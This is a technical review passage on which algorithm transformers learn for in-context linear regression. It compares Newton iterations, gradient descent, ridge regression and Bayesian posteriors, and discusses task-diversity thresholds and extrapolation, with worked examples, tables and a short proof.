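Standard transformers seem to converge faster than plain gradient descent allows. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared them with a Newton iteration that approximates the inverse of S:

M ← 2M − MSM, with the estimate w = MXᵀy.

In one dimension, Newton's method can find 1/s without division. It starts from a guess m and repeats m ← 2m − sm². If the relative error is e = 1 − sm, the next relative error is 1 − 2sm + s²m² = e². The method is fast because each iteration squares the error, whereas each gradient step only multiplies it by a constant.

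Suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, gradient descent uses the update w ← w − (Sw − Xᵀy) with learning rate 1, and Newton's method starts with M equal to the identity. Both methods remove the error in the eigenvalue-1 direction by the first step. In the eigenvalue-0.01 direction, k gradient steps leave a fraction 0.99ᵏ of the error, while k Newton iterations leave 0.99 to the power 2ᵏ.

| Steps | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton |
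|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 73% |
| 7 | 93% | 28% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.003% |

From this start, k Newton iterations give exactly the same estimate as 2ᵏ gradient steps. Because the two methods pass through the same estimates, we can distinguish them only by how much progress they make per step.

A test to distinguish the two methods therefore needs a context with a small eigenvalue, and both w and the query must have a component in the weak direction. Both methods correctly predict the label of a query along the strong direction, and if both eigenvalues are near 1, neither method leaves a visible error after ten steps. Shrinking all the inputs also works if the rate and the starting M stay fixed, because inputs a tenth as large turn an eigenvalue of 1 into 0.01.

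The methods also differ on large inputs. If an eigenvalue is 3, ten gradient steps multiply the error by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, while ten Newton iterations multiply it by 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. The noiseless posterior mean is exact for all these contexts if they contain enough examples to determine w.

How fast Newton's iteration converges also depends on the starting matrix. Fu and colleagues start from M = αS instead of the identity. With α = 1, the initial error in the weak direction is 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and ten Newton iterations still leave about 90% of it. Reducing it to 0.003% takes 17 iterations. A reader who compares errors at only one depth could therefore mistake a Newton iteration for gradient descent.

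### Comparing layers with iterations

Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of network as Garg and colleagues, on the same noiseless regression tasks. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a separate readout for every layer. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that would produce errors most similar to each layer's.

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. The overall similarity scores, 0.991 for Newton and 0.957 for gradient descent, distinguished the two methods much less clearly because both end at the same solution.

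The network made equally steady progress relative to BFGS, another algorithm that uses the curvature of the loss, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, not the Newton iteration in particular. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on the same tasks, but the LSTMs' predictions did not improve from layer to layer.

Their experiments included a direct counterpart to the conditioning example. They gave the input covariance ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, and rotated its directions at random for every sequence. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Because the directions changed each time, no preconditioner fixed in the weights could have corrected the poor conditioning. This is strong evidence against plain or fixed-preconditioner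 gradient descent in this network. However, the experiment didn't test extrapolation, because the training and test contexts came from the same distribution.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. Three layers prepare M = αS and five read out the prediction. In the layers between, each token stores Mx next to x. An attention layer adds up the vectors Mxᵢ, each weighted by the dot product of Mxᵢ with x, which gives MSMx. Combining this with the stored Mx gives (2M − MSM)x, the next iterate. The construction uses a different kind of attention from the trained network and needs one layer per iteration, whereas each layer of the trained network seemed to make three iterations' progress. So it shows that transformers can express the algorithm but does not explain what the trained network learned.

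It would also extrapolate poorly to large inputs. The weights fix α, and the iteration diverges if αλ² exceeds 2 for any eigenvalue λ of S. Multiplying the inputs by c multiplies λ² by c⁴. If αλ² is 1 for the largest eigenvalue seen in training, making the inputs about 19% larger reaches the limit. An algorithm that chose α separately for each context would not have this problem.

In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed how to construct a linear attention model that performs T Newton iterations in T + 3 layers. They also trained linear attention models with one to six layers on ten-dimensional regression with 50 examples. On ordinary inputs, the models' outputs lay between those of the Newton iteration and a third-order version that cubes the error at each step.

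Giannou and colleagues explain this by counting powers. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so it can at most triple the highest power of the data. A Newton iteration roughly doubles that power, and the third-order version triples it but starts from a higher power after one step. Three Newton iterations per layer would therefore multiply the highest power by about eight, which a linear attention layer cannot do. Either the softmax and feed-forward layers in the GPT-2-style network contribute a great deal, or the network's match with Newton is only approximate.

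The algorithm that best described the linear models on ordinary inputs gave wrong predictions outside the training range. Giannou and colleagues kept w fixed and varied one coordinate of the query beyond the range that covers at least 99% of training values. Gradient descent and Newton iterations both give predictions that are linear in the query, but the trained models' outputs no longer followed the linear function. One possible reason is that these models let the query token attend to itself, so their outputs can include terms with the cube and higher powers of the query. Like the stray weight on the average of yᵢ² discussed earlier, such terms can be negligible on ordinary inputs but large outside the training range.

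### How depth and noise change the closest algorithm

Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that the textbook algorithm that best matches a network depends on the network's depth. They measured agreement in two ways. The first was the average squared difference between the network's predictions and a reference algorithm's predictions on the same prompts. For the second, they gave the network many queries with the same context, fitted a linear function to its outputs, and compared the fitted weight vector with the reference algorithm's.

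On noiseless problems with fewer examples than dimensions, the shallowest networks were closest to gradient descent. Networks of intermediate depth were closer to ridge regression, and the deepest matched least squares. With noisy labels, deep networks instead matched ridge regression.

Unfinished gradient descent can look like ridge regression, so this apparent switch between three algorithms may not be one. With the earlier eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, ten gradient steps recover 100% of w in the strong direction and 10% in the weak one, while ridge regression with penalty 0.1 recovers 91% and 9%. A network that had too few layers for its gradient or Newton steps to converge would therefore be close to ridge regression on noiseless data, even without any penalty. Unfinished descent and actual ridge regression would behave differently on longer contexts. Repeating every example 100 times multiplies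 the eigenvalues by 100, and ridge regression with the same penalty then recovers more than 90% of w in both directions. Gradient steps on the average loss would give the same estimate as before.

Noise can also lead models to learn algorithms that do not appear in textbooks. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that linear attention models trained on regression problems with unknown, varying noise levels learned a form of preconditioned gradient descent with momentum-like behavior. Each update also reflected earlier ones. The models adjusted their step sizes to the noise and outperformed the standard baselines. A comparison limited to gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares would have missed this algorithm.

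Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover two intermediate results from the activations of each layer: the vector Xᵀy, which all these algorithms use, and the least squares weight vector. The probes could recover both, with Xᵀy available in earlier layers than the weight vector. The probes did worse on a control network trained on tasks that all had the same w.

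This order is consistent with a computation that first summarizes the data and then solves for w. It does not show which algorithm the network uses, because gradient descent, the Newton iteration and a direct solution of the ridge equations would all produce it. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the decoded vector to make its prediction.

### One update rule with two names

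A model's weights can provide more conclusive evidence of its algorithm than its outputs can. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention models to fill in a missing block D of a matrix from the other blocks, A, B and C. Regression is the special case where the columns of A are the context inputs, B holds their labels, C is the query and D is its label. The matrices were 20 by 20 with condition numbers around 1,000, and half of them contained noise.

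Lutz and colleagues removed attention heads and rounded small weights to zero while checking that performance did not suffer. One head per layer was enough, and three numbers per layer described almost everything that remained. In each layer, the context inputs change as follows:

A ← (I − cρAAᵀ)A, with c ≈ 1.

The factor ρ sets the scale, and the layer also takes a step toward the missing block. These formulas reproduced the activations after every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. Essentially the same rule appeared in models that had to compress the inputs in each attention layer and in models whose attention heads each received only part of the data.

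This is the input transformation from GD++, since AAᵀ equals S. Lutz and colleagues equate their rule with GD++ for single-label regression, but argue that it is closer to a Newton iteration. Repeating the transformation makes the nonzero singular values of A more equal, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. They prove this rate for c = 1/3 and a prediction-step constant of 1. The trained values were about 1 and 1.9, so the theorem does not strictly cover the trained models.

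The dispute between gradient descent and Newton's method is therefore partly about names. Plain gradient descent cannot explain how fast deep models converge, but gradient descent on inputs that improve from layer to layer can be as fast as Newton's method. For predicting extrapolation, the update's formula and the origin of its constants matter more than its name.

The extracted algorithm sets the scale ρ to 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the current matrix, so it can adapt to inputs of any size. The trained network instead uses a fixed ρ in each layer, which reflects the largest ‖A‖ in typical training batches. If we double a matrix that has this norm, the first layer multiplies its largest singular value by 1 − 4 = −3 instead of shrinking it to about zero. Lutz and colleagues showed that the extracted algorithm works well on 240-by-240 matrices with condition numbers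 up to 100,000, but these tests do not show that the trained network extrapolates in the same way.

### Gradient steps written out as a chain of thought

A network can also take repeated steps without extra layers if it outputs each intermediate estimate and uses it as input for the next step. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a single linear attention layer that outputs an estimate of w, appends it to the context as a new token, and repeats. The layer can then take one gradient step for each token it generates, instead of only one in total.

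Huang and colleagues trained the layer to reproduce the successive estimates of gradient descent with a chosen learning rate η, followed by the true w. They proved that gradient flow brings the training loss close to zero for standard Gaussian inputs, given enough examples and a number of steps proportional to log d. The proof requires η to be between 0.1 and 0.9 and the initial weights to have a special form. In experiments with ordinary random initial weights, ten dimensions and η = 0.4, the trained weights had the predicted structure.

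They also proved a guarantee for inputs with a new covariance matrix. The trained layer still recovers w if every eigenvalue λ of that matrix satisfies

δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

for some constant δ > 0. Within this range, 1 − ηλ lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, so every step shrinks the error. The number of steps may exceed the number used in training. The layer reads its own imperfect estimates rather than the exact ones it saw in training, but the proof shows that the resulting errors do not build up.

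With η = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the range runs from 0.25 to 4.75, while all the training eigenvalues were 1. If we halve the inputs, λ becomes 0.25 and, in a long context, each step leaves 90% of the error. Ten steps leave 35%, and 40 steps leave 1.5%. If we double the inputs, λ becomes 4, and ten steps leave only 0.6%. The single preconditioned step described earlier would overestimate w fourfold here, so repeating steps at the same rate can correct for a change of scale that a single step cannot. If we triple the inputs, λ becomes 9, which is outside the range. Each step then multiplies the error by −2.6, and after ten steps the error is about 14,000 times larger.

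Here we can predict from the learned algorithm where the network will extrapolate and where it will fail, whereas the noiseless posterior mean would recover w at all these scales. But Huang and colleagues chose the algorithm and trained the network to imitate it. Their theorem supports predictions from a known mechanism, but it doesn't show how often we can identify the mechanism in a network trained only on final answers.

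## Ridge regression after training on a finite set of tasks

Experimenters can test which theory better describes a network trained only on final answers by drawing its training tasks from a fixed, finite list. The Bayes posterior under this training prior and ridge regression then make different predictions, and both are easy to calculate. Raventós and colleagues ran this experiment, the most direct test of a learned algorithm against the Bayes posterior.

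### Two optimal predictors

Before training, they drew M vectors w₁, ..., w_M from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions, where M is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen at random, with new Gaussian inputs and new label noise of variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence had 16 labels, and the network predicted each one from the pairs before it, so it solved problems with 0 to 15 examples. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, and a standard run used 128 million sequences.

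The lowest possible training loss belongs to the posterior mean under a uniform prior on the list. This finite-task posterior predicts x·ŵ with

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

If every sequence had instead used a new Gaussian vector, the best predictor would have been ridge regression with penalty σ²:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

To compute the first estimate, a network has to store the whole list in its weights. The second needs only the context.

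Even with a long list of training tasks, the finite-task posterior is much better than ridge regression on those tasks and much worse on new ones. With M = 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks and a context of 15 examples, ridge regression makes a squared error of about 0.3 beyond the label noise, both on training tasks and on new Gaussian tasks. On a training task, the finite-task posterior puts almost all its weight on the right vector and makes almost no error beyond the label noise. On a new task, it usually still puts nearly all its weight on a single listed vector, but even the nearest one is typically at a squared distance of about 0.8 from the new w.

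### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 2⁶ training tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-task posterior. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and did much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its errors on both kinds of task moved from the posterior's toward ridge regression's. It became far more accurate than the finite-task posterior on new tasks, but less accurate on training tasks.

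A network that has not finished training could show the same pattern, so Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of data without adding tasks. They doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per training step, and in separate runs doubled the number of steps. If the network were slowly approaching the lowest possible loss, more data should have brought it closer to the finite-task posterior at every M. Both ways of adding data did this only up to the same threshold, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Beyond it, more data moved the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, although the finite-task posterior would have given a lower training loss.

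The networks on either side of the threshold also differ on tasks that lie between training tasks. The experimenters tested the networks on blends of two training vectors, rescaled to the pair's average length. Two random Gaussian vectors in eight dimensions are roughly perpendicular, so the rescaled midpoint is at a squared distance of about 4.7 from each. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 8, and choosing either training vector would remove less than half of that. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer did as badly on these blends as the finite-task posterior. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the posterior but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint.

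These results show that the posterior under the actual training prior does not describe the networks above the threshold, but a posterior under a different prior, such as a Gaussian, still might. The test also involved only mild extrapolation. The new vectors had zero probability in training, but they came from the same Gaussian as the training vectors, and the distributions of inputs and noise did not change. A network could match ridge regression here and still differ from it on much larger inputs.

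Training can also lead to predictors other than ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues drew the listed vectors from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian, they found a threshold in the same range. Ridge regression is not optimal for such tasks, so they compared against a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. Above the threshold, more training on a finite list improved performance on new Laplace tasks. The networks seem to have learned the best predictor for the distribution that generated the list, even though they trained on only a finite sample from it.

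### Dimension, blurred memories and model size

To measure how the threshold depends on dimension, Raventós and colleagues trained a larger model on tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension.

In higher dimensions, the finite-task posterior needs many more training tasks to approximate ridge regression. Halving the squared distance from a new task to the nearest training task takes about 2^(d/2) times as many tasks in d dimensions, which is 16 times as many in 8 dimensions and 65,536 times as many in 32. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the finite-task posterior moved further from it as the dimension increased. Dense coverage of the task space therefore does not fully explain why transformers resemble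 ridge regression.

Perhaps the network computes the posterior from an imprecise memory of the list. Raventós and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing each listed vector with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, choosing the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks, the transformer still outperformed this smoothed posterior.

That is good evidence against a blur that only adds clouds to the listed vectors. Such a blur always makes the prior wider than the Gaussian the vectors came from, so no cloud width reproduces ridge regression on a finite list. A blur that also pulled the cloud centers toward zero could reproduce it.

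The threshold also depends on the network and its training. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but it also made networks above the threshold match ridge regression less closely. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Making the eight-layer model wider had no effect. Two networks with the same training prior and loss function can therefore extrapolate differently because one is larger. A plausible explanation is that larger networks can store longer lists of tasks, while weight decay discourages storing them.

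For the smaller transformer, Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks, then measured the loss of the averaged network. When the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, averaging raised the loss only slightly, so the two solutions lay in the same low-loss region. With shorter lists, the averaged network was much worse than either original. This suggests that the networks above the threshold had found nearly the same solution as those trained on unlimited tasks.

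### One training run, two ways of extrapolating

Panwar and colleagues found that a network can also move from ridge regression toward the finite-task posterior during training on the same regression problem. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, the error on new tasks first fell to the level of ridge regression and then rose, ending between ridge regression and the finite-task posterior. They called this forgetting. The error on training tasks stayed low, so the training loss alone would not have shown the change.

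Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in two-layer transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used eight dimensions, 16 examples and noise variance 0.125, trained for 150,000 steps, and recorded when each network had its lowest error on new tasks.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Closest predictor at the end |
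|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Finite-task posterior |
| 64 | 9,200 | Finite-task posterior |
| 128 | 14,700 | Finite-task posterior |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

The network trained on 128 tasks came close to ridge regression about a tenth of the way through training, and only later moved to the finite-task posterior. Two checkpoints from this run extrapolate differently even though they have the same architecture, training prior and loss function. The threshold here was a few hundred tasks, compared with more than 16,000 in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues. The networks here were shallower and wider and the noise was lower, so the thresholds are not directly comparable.

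Carroll and colleagues also showed that we can detect this change from a network's predictions on a training task, without testing it on new tasks. Every list in their experiment contained the same first task. They collected all the networks' predictions on sequences from this task, at thousands of checkpoints, and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second most important direction largely matched the difference between ridge regression and the finite-task posterior. Each network's predictions moved along this direction and then reversed at about the step where its error on new tasks was lowest. The method works because the two predictors disagree on training tasks too, especially when the context has only a few examples.

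### Why ridge regression comes first

If the finite-task posterior has a lower loss, why does training find ridge regression at all? Carroll and colleagues explain this with a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow it from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights, which is separate from the inference over tasks discussed so far. In this theory, after n samples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

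n × loss + λ log n.

The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity and works like a count of effective parameters. Carroll and colleagues estimated it from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around the trained solution.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution can be preferred at first but not after more samples. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the finite-task posterior but a complexity 20 lower. It is then preferred up to about 20,000 samples, or about 250,000 if the loss difference is only 0.001. Lengthening the list of training tasks makes the two predictors more similar on those tasks, which shrinks the loss difference, and should also make the list more complex to store. Both effects would keep the network near ridge regression for longer.

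The measurements broadly agreed with this account. The loss difference shrank as M grew, and the estimated complexity of the networks that ended near the finite-task posterior rose with M. It overtook the complexity of the ridge solution at about the task diversity where the temporary ridge phase appeared. However, the estimate stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which the account did not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks had not fully stored their lists of tasks.

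A larger problem is that the theory predicts networks will always eventually stop using ridge regression, however long the list of tasks, but the networks above the threshold never did. They may lack the capacity to store the list, need more training, or lose their ability to change late in training. Gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian theory of weights. Carroll and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

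Raventós and colleagues looked for signs of undertraining in their smaller transformer. With few training tasks, the step at which the network was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling M about doubled it. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended at 2 million steps, later than this pattern predicted. This is evidence for a real change in the learning process, although the learning rate fell to zero over the run, which may have prevented the network from changing late in training.

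*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a different explanation. It applies kernel regression, which learns only the weights on a fixed set of features, to the same tasks. Its theory, which relies on several approximations, describes the finite-task posterior as a sum of polynomials in the prompt. Kernel regression learns the simple terms from little data but needs much more to learn the complicated ones.

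It first learns to predict with the average of the training tasks. If this average is zero, the next important term is proportional to

x · Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which is the prediction of one gradient step from zero. Turnbull and Simon calculate that this term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of w from L examples in d dimensions. This equals the multiplier b of the optimal linear attention layer for noiseless data. With 15 examples in eight dimensions it is 62.5%, and the fraction approaches 100% as contexts get longer. The same term is the first approximation to ridge regression. On this account, a network that generalizes has learned only the simplest part of the finite-task posterior, and further training adds the parts that depend on the particular list.

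Those later parts depend on the shape of the list, such as its skew and how heavy its tails are. The number of tasks then matters mainly because a long random list looks more like a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four tasks in three dimensions. They placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that the tasks had mean zero and equal variance in every direction. A model with fixed random features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and still did so after a billion training sequences. The finite-task posterior cannot predict with a vector outside that tetrahedron.

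Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. All the lists had mean zero and equal variance in every direction, but they differed in their fourth-order statistics, which describe the tails. Every network first approached ridge regression. With an ordinary Gaussian list, the network then moved toward memorization. When they reduced the fourth-order term to 30%, it did so later, and when they removed the term, the network kept generalizing throughout training. Since every list had 256 tasks, no threshold stated only as a number of tasks can hold in general. The posteriors for these lists also differed too little to explain the timing of memorization.

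Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization on these tasks is underfitting. Their theory supports this for kernel methods, which eventually memorize any finite list of tasks. The evidence is weaker for transformers above the threshold, because training the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues on eight times as much data moved it closer to ridge regression. No finite experiment can show what would happen with unlimited training.

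The pattern extends beyond regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that raising task diversity consistently moved transformers from memorizing to generalizing predictors in several kinds of task. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the order of the two phases for documents generated from a mixture of topics. The general solution again appears first, and it lasts longer when there are more topics. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that memorization disappears when transformers are trained on more than about 5,000 Markov chains.

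### An exact theory for linear attention

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the errors of a single linear attention layer, which can be used to calculate how the number of tasks affects generalization. The formulas apply in the limit of high dimension d, with the context length and the number of tasks k growing in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences in proportion to d². These proportions match what the layer must learn, because it takes about d examples to estimate w and about d tasks to estimate how tasks vary, and the layer has about d² relevant weights. Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

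Their measure of memorization is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has a difference of zero because it treats both alike. For the trained layer with very long contexts, a very large number of training sequences and no label noise, the difference divided by the variance of the labels is

1 − k/d if k < d, and 0 if k > d.

Label noise can enlarge the difference below the transition, but it does not move the transition.

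This follows from the projection described earlier, which keeps only the part of w in the span of the training tasks. In 100 dimensions, 50 random tasks span half of the space, so the layer loses on average half the squared length of a new w. Once there are at least 100 tasks, they span the whole space and the layer loses nothing. With contexts of ordinary length, the difference shrinks in proportion to d/k, so some of it remains at k = d. Lu and colleagues argue that the difference shrinks much more slowly for the finite-task posterior, because the list would need a number of tasks exponential in d to resemble the Gaussian.

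The transition in linear attention therefore comes at one task per dimension, compared with about 2,000 per dimension in the transformers of Raventós and colleagues. These transitions are different because a linear attention layer cannot represent the finite-task posterior, as Turnbull and Simon point out, so it cannot switch between that predictor and a general one. The theory of Lu and colleagues shows how many tasks the layer needs to learn a general solution, but not when a more flexible network will switch from that solution to memorizing its training tasks.

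Linear attention can still overfit to a small set of training tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks the errors of a linear attention model during training in ten dimensions. The error on new tasks fell steadily with 100 training tasks, but with 10 it rose while the training loss kept falling. This is probably because ten random tasks vary much more in some directions than in others, and the layer adapts to this uneven spread.

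Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The difference in error between new and training tasks followed nearly the same curve against k/d in all three cases, and approached zero slightly below one task per dimension. This supports the proportional scaling in standard architectures. But these networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, whereas Raventós and colleagues generated new ones throughout. A small difference in error also doesn't identify the algorithm, since any method that ignores the list of training tasks would produce it.

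### How widely the tasks are spread

Task diversity depends on how much of a sphere the tasks cover as well as on their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, transformers solved tasks outside the training cap only once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its center. This angle did not depend on the dimension of the problem or on whether the network had two, three or ten layers, but label noise with variance 0.25 raised it to about 135 degrees. By contrast, the threshold number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues found grew with dimension and, in small models, with depth.

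The posterior under the training prior would not do this well. Take a unit vector w that is 175 degrees from the center of a 120-degree cap. The nearest training task is 55 degrees away, at a squared distance of about 0.85. With a little assumed noise and a long context, the posterior concentrates near the edge of the cap, so its error is also about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. On these distant tasks, transformers trained on caps wider than the transition had errors close to zero. Even those trained on 45-degree caps did somewhat better than the posterior.

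The span of the training tasks does not explain the transition either. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that span the whole space, so if span were the explanation, a 15-degree cap should be enough. A narrow cap does provide a strong prior that a network can use. On short contexts, networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees predicted tasks inside the cap better than least squares did. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, although their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions.

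The experimenters then varied both kinds of diversity together by training 480 networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of different widths. With too few tasks, the networks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded inside the cap but failed outside it. They succeeded on the far side of the sphere only when the list was long and the cap was wide.

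## Whether a different prior explains the same behavior

Networks trained on long lists of tasks did not use the posterior under those lists, but they may have used the posterior under another prior. Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior on w, so "the network runs ridge regression" and "the network is Bayesian, with a prior wider than its list of training tasks" describe the same function.

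### Ridge regression as a Gaussian posterior

The calculation is short in one dimension. Suppose that y = wx plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and define

a = Σx²/σ² and b = Σxy/σ².

Up to a factor that does not involve w, the likelihood is exp(bw − aw²/2), so a and b contain everything the context reveals about w. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² multiplies the likelihood by exp(−w²/2τ²). The product is again Gaussian, with mean

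b/(a + 1/τ²) = Σxy/(Σx² + σ²/τ²).

This is ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ². The same steps in d dimensions give the matrix formula.

Because the two formulas are equal, no prompt can distinguish between the two descriptions. Experimenters can only test whether one prior, fixed in advance, accounts for all of a network's outputs. A Gaussian prior with a fixed noise variance implies the same penalty for every context, so if that prior accounts for the outputs, the penalty that fits ordinary prompts must also fit longer contexts and larger inputs.

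Changing the fixed penalty in ridge regression can't explain how the transformer of Garg and colleagues extrapolates. After 40 examples, its error was 0.0006 on ordinary inputs and 0.58 on tripled ones. Under ridge regression with any fixed penalty, tripling the inputs can multiply the squared error on noiseless labels by at most 9, to 0.0054, because the labels triple and the estimate of the weights w can only improve. The Bayesian theory could still fit the larger error if the network acts as though larger inputs have noisier labels. But nothing in the training data suggested this, and the explanation yields no prediction unless someone specifies the assumed noise before seeing the errors.

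The network's layers can provide further evidence about which description is right. An unfinished Newton iteration leaves errors that depend on the number of layers and the eigenvalues of the inputs, whereas the exact posterior mean depends only on the prior, the noise and the context. Changing the training prior is less informative, because under either description the training loss favors the penalty that matches the new prior.

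### One gradient step has no matching prior

A different prior cannot explain every algorithm's behavior. For example, with known Gaussian noise, one gradient step from zero does not give the posterior mean under any prior on w that is independent of the inputs.

To prove this, let π be any such prior and define the normalizer

Z(a, b) = ∫ exp(bw − aw²/2) π(w) dw.

Differentiating with respect to b brings down a factor of w, so the posterior mean is (∂Z/∂b)/Z. Differentiating twice with respect to b brings down w², while differentiating once with respect to a brings down −w²/2. Therefore

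∂Z/∂a = −½ ∂²Z/∂b².

With k examples and learning rate η, one gradient step gives η(1/k)Σxy, which equals cb with c = ησ²/k. For a fixed k, c does not depend on the size of the inputs. If cb were the posterior mean for every a and b, integrating over b would give

Z(a, b) = g(a) exp(cb²/2), where g(a) = Z(a, 0).

Substituting this into the previous equation and dividing by the exponential leaves

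g′(a) = −½(c + c²b²) g(a).

The left side does not depend on b, and g(a) is positive, so c must be zero. A gradient step is therefore a posterior mean only when its size is zero, which corresponds to certainty that w = 0.

Intuitively, the slope of the posterior mean of w with respect to b equals the posterior variance of w. For a gradient step this slope is always c, so to match it, the posterior variance would have to stay at c however informative the inputs were.

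If the multiplier c may depend on a, the same substitution gives c′ = −c², whose nonzero solutions are c = 1/(a + constant). A positive constant gives ridge regression. A constant of zero gives least squares, which is the limit as the width of the Gaussian prior grows without bound. The proof also covers preconditioned steps in d dimensions, because we can choose contexts whose inputs all lie along one line.

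For example, the linear attention layer described earlier was trained on two-example contexts in which every input is 1. It multiplies the average of xy by 2/3, which on those contexts is exactly ridge regression with penalty 1. The last column below gives the penalty ridge regression would need to match the layer's output on other contexts, again for the query x = 1.

| Context | Ridge, penalty 1 | Linear attention layer | Penalty needed to match the layer |
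|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) twice | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) ten times | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5 |
| (2, 6) twice | 2.7 | 8.0 | −5 |

No Gaussian prior corresponds to a negative penalty. If the prior may depend on the inputs, a suitable Gaussian exists when the average squared input is below 1/η. When the average is above 1/η, the step overshoots the least-squares solution, and no proper prior explains the behavior, even one chosen for those inputs.

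The equation for Z also gives a test that covers all priors at once. If m is the posterior mean under any prior that is independent of the inputs, then

∂m/∂a = −½ ∂/∂b (m² + ∂m/∂b).

An experimenter could rule out every such prior without proposing one by varying the labels and inputs of one-dimensional contexts and measuring both sides on a trained network. A simpler check is to compare two contexts with the same a and b, which must give the same output under any such prior. Ten copies of (1, 3) and the single example (3.16, 9.49) have the same a and b up to rounding, but the layer outputs 2.0 for the first and 20 for the second.

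### Priors that extend beyond the training tasks

The Bayesian reply is more convincing when the same kind of wider prior explains behavior on several problems. Panwar and colleagues found a case where that prior is not Gaussian. Each of their functions had ten inputs and combined ten of the 55 products xᵢxⱼ, including squares. Each network trained on between 10 and 5,000 fixed sets of terms, out of about 29 billion possible.

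Networks trained on few sets of terms did poorly on new sets. With many training sets, the errors on old and new sets became identical. They also approached the errors of Lasso, a regression method that favors solutions with few nonzero weights, applied to all 55 terms. These networks seem to have learned that only a few terms matter, without being restricted to the sets in training. A wider prior describes this well. The exact posterior required too much computation, so Panwar and colleagues instead compared these networks with a transformer trained on all possible sets. Their agreement shows that the networks behave alike, but not that any of them computes a posterior.

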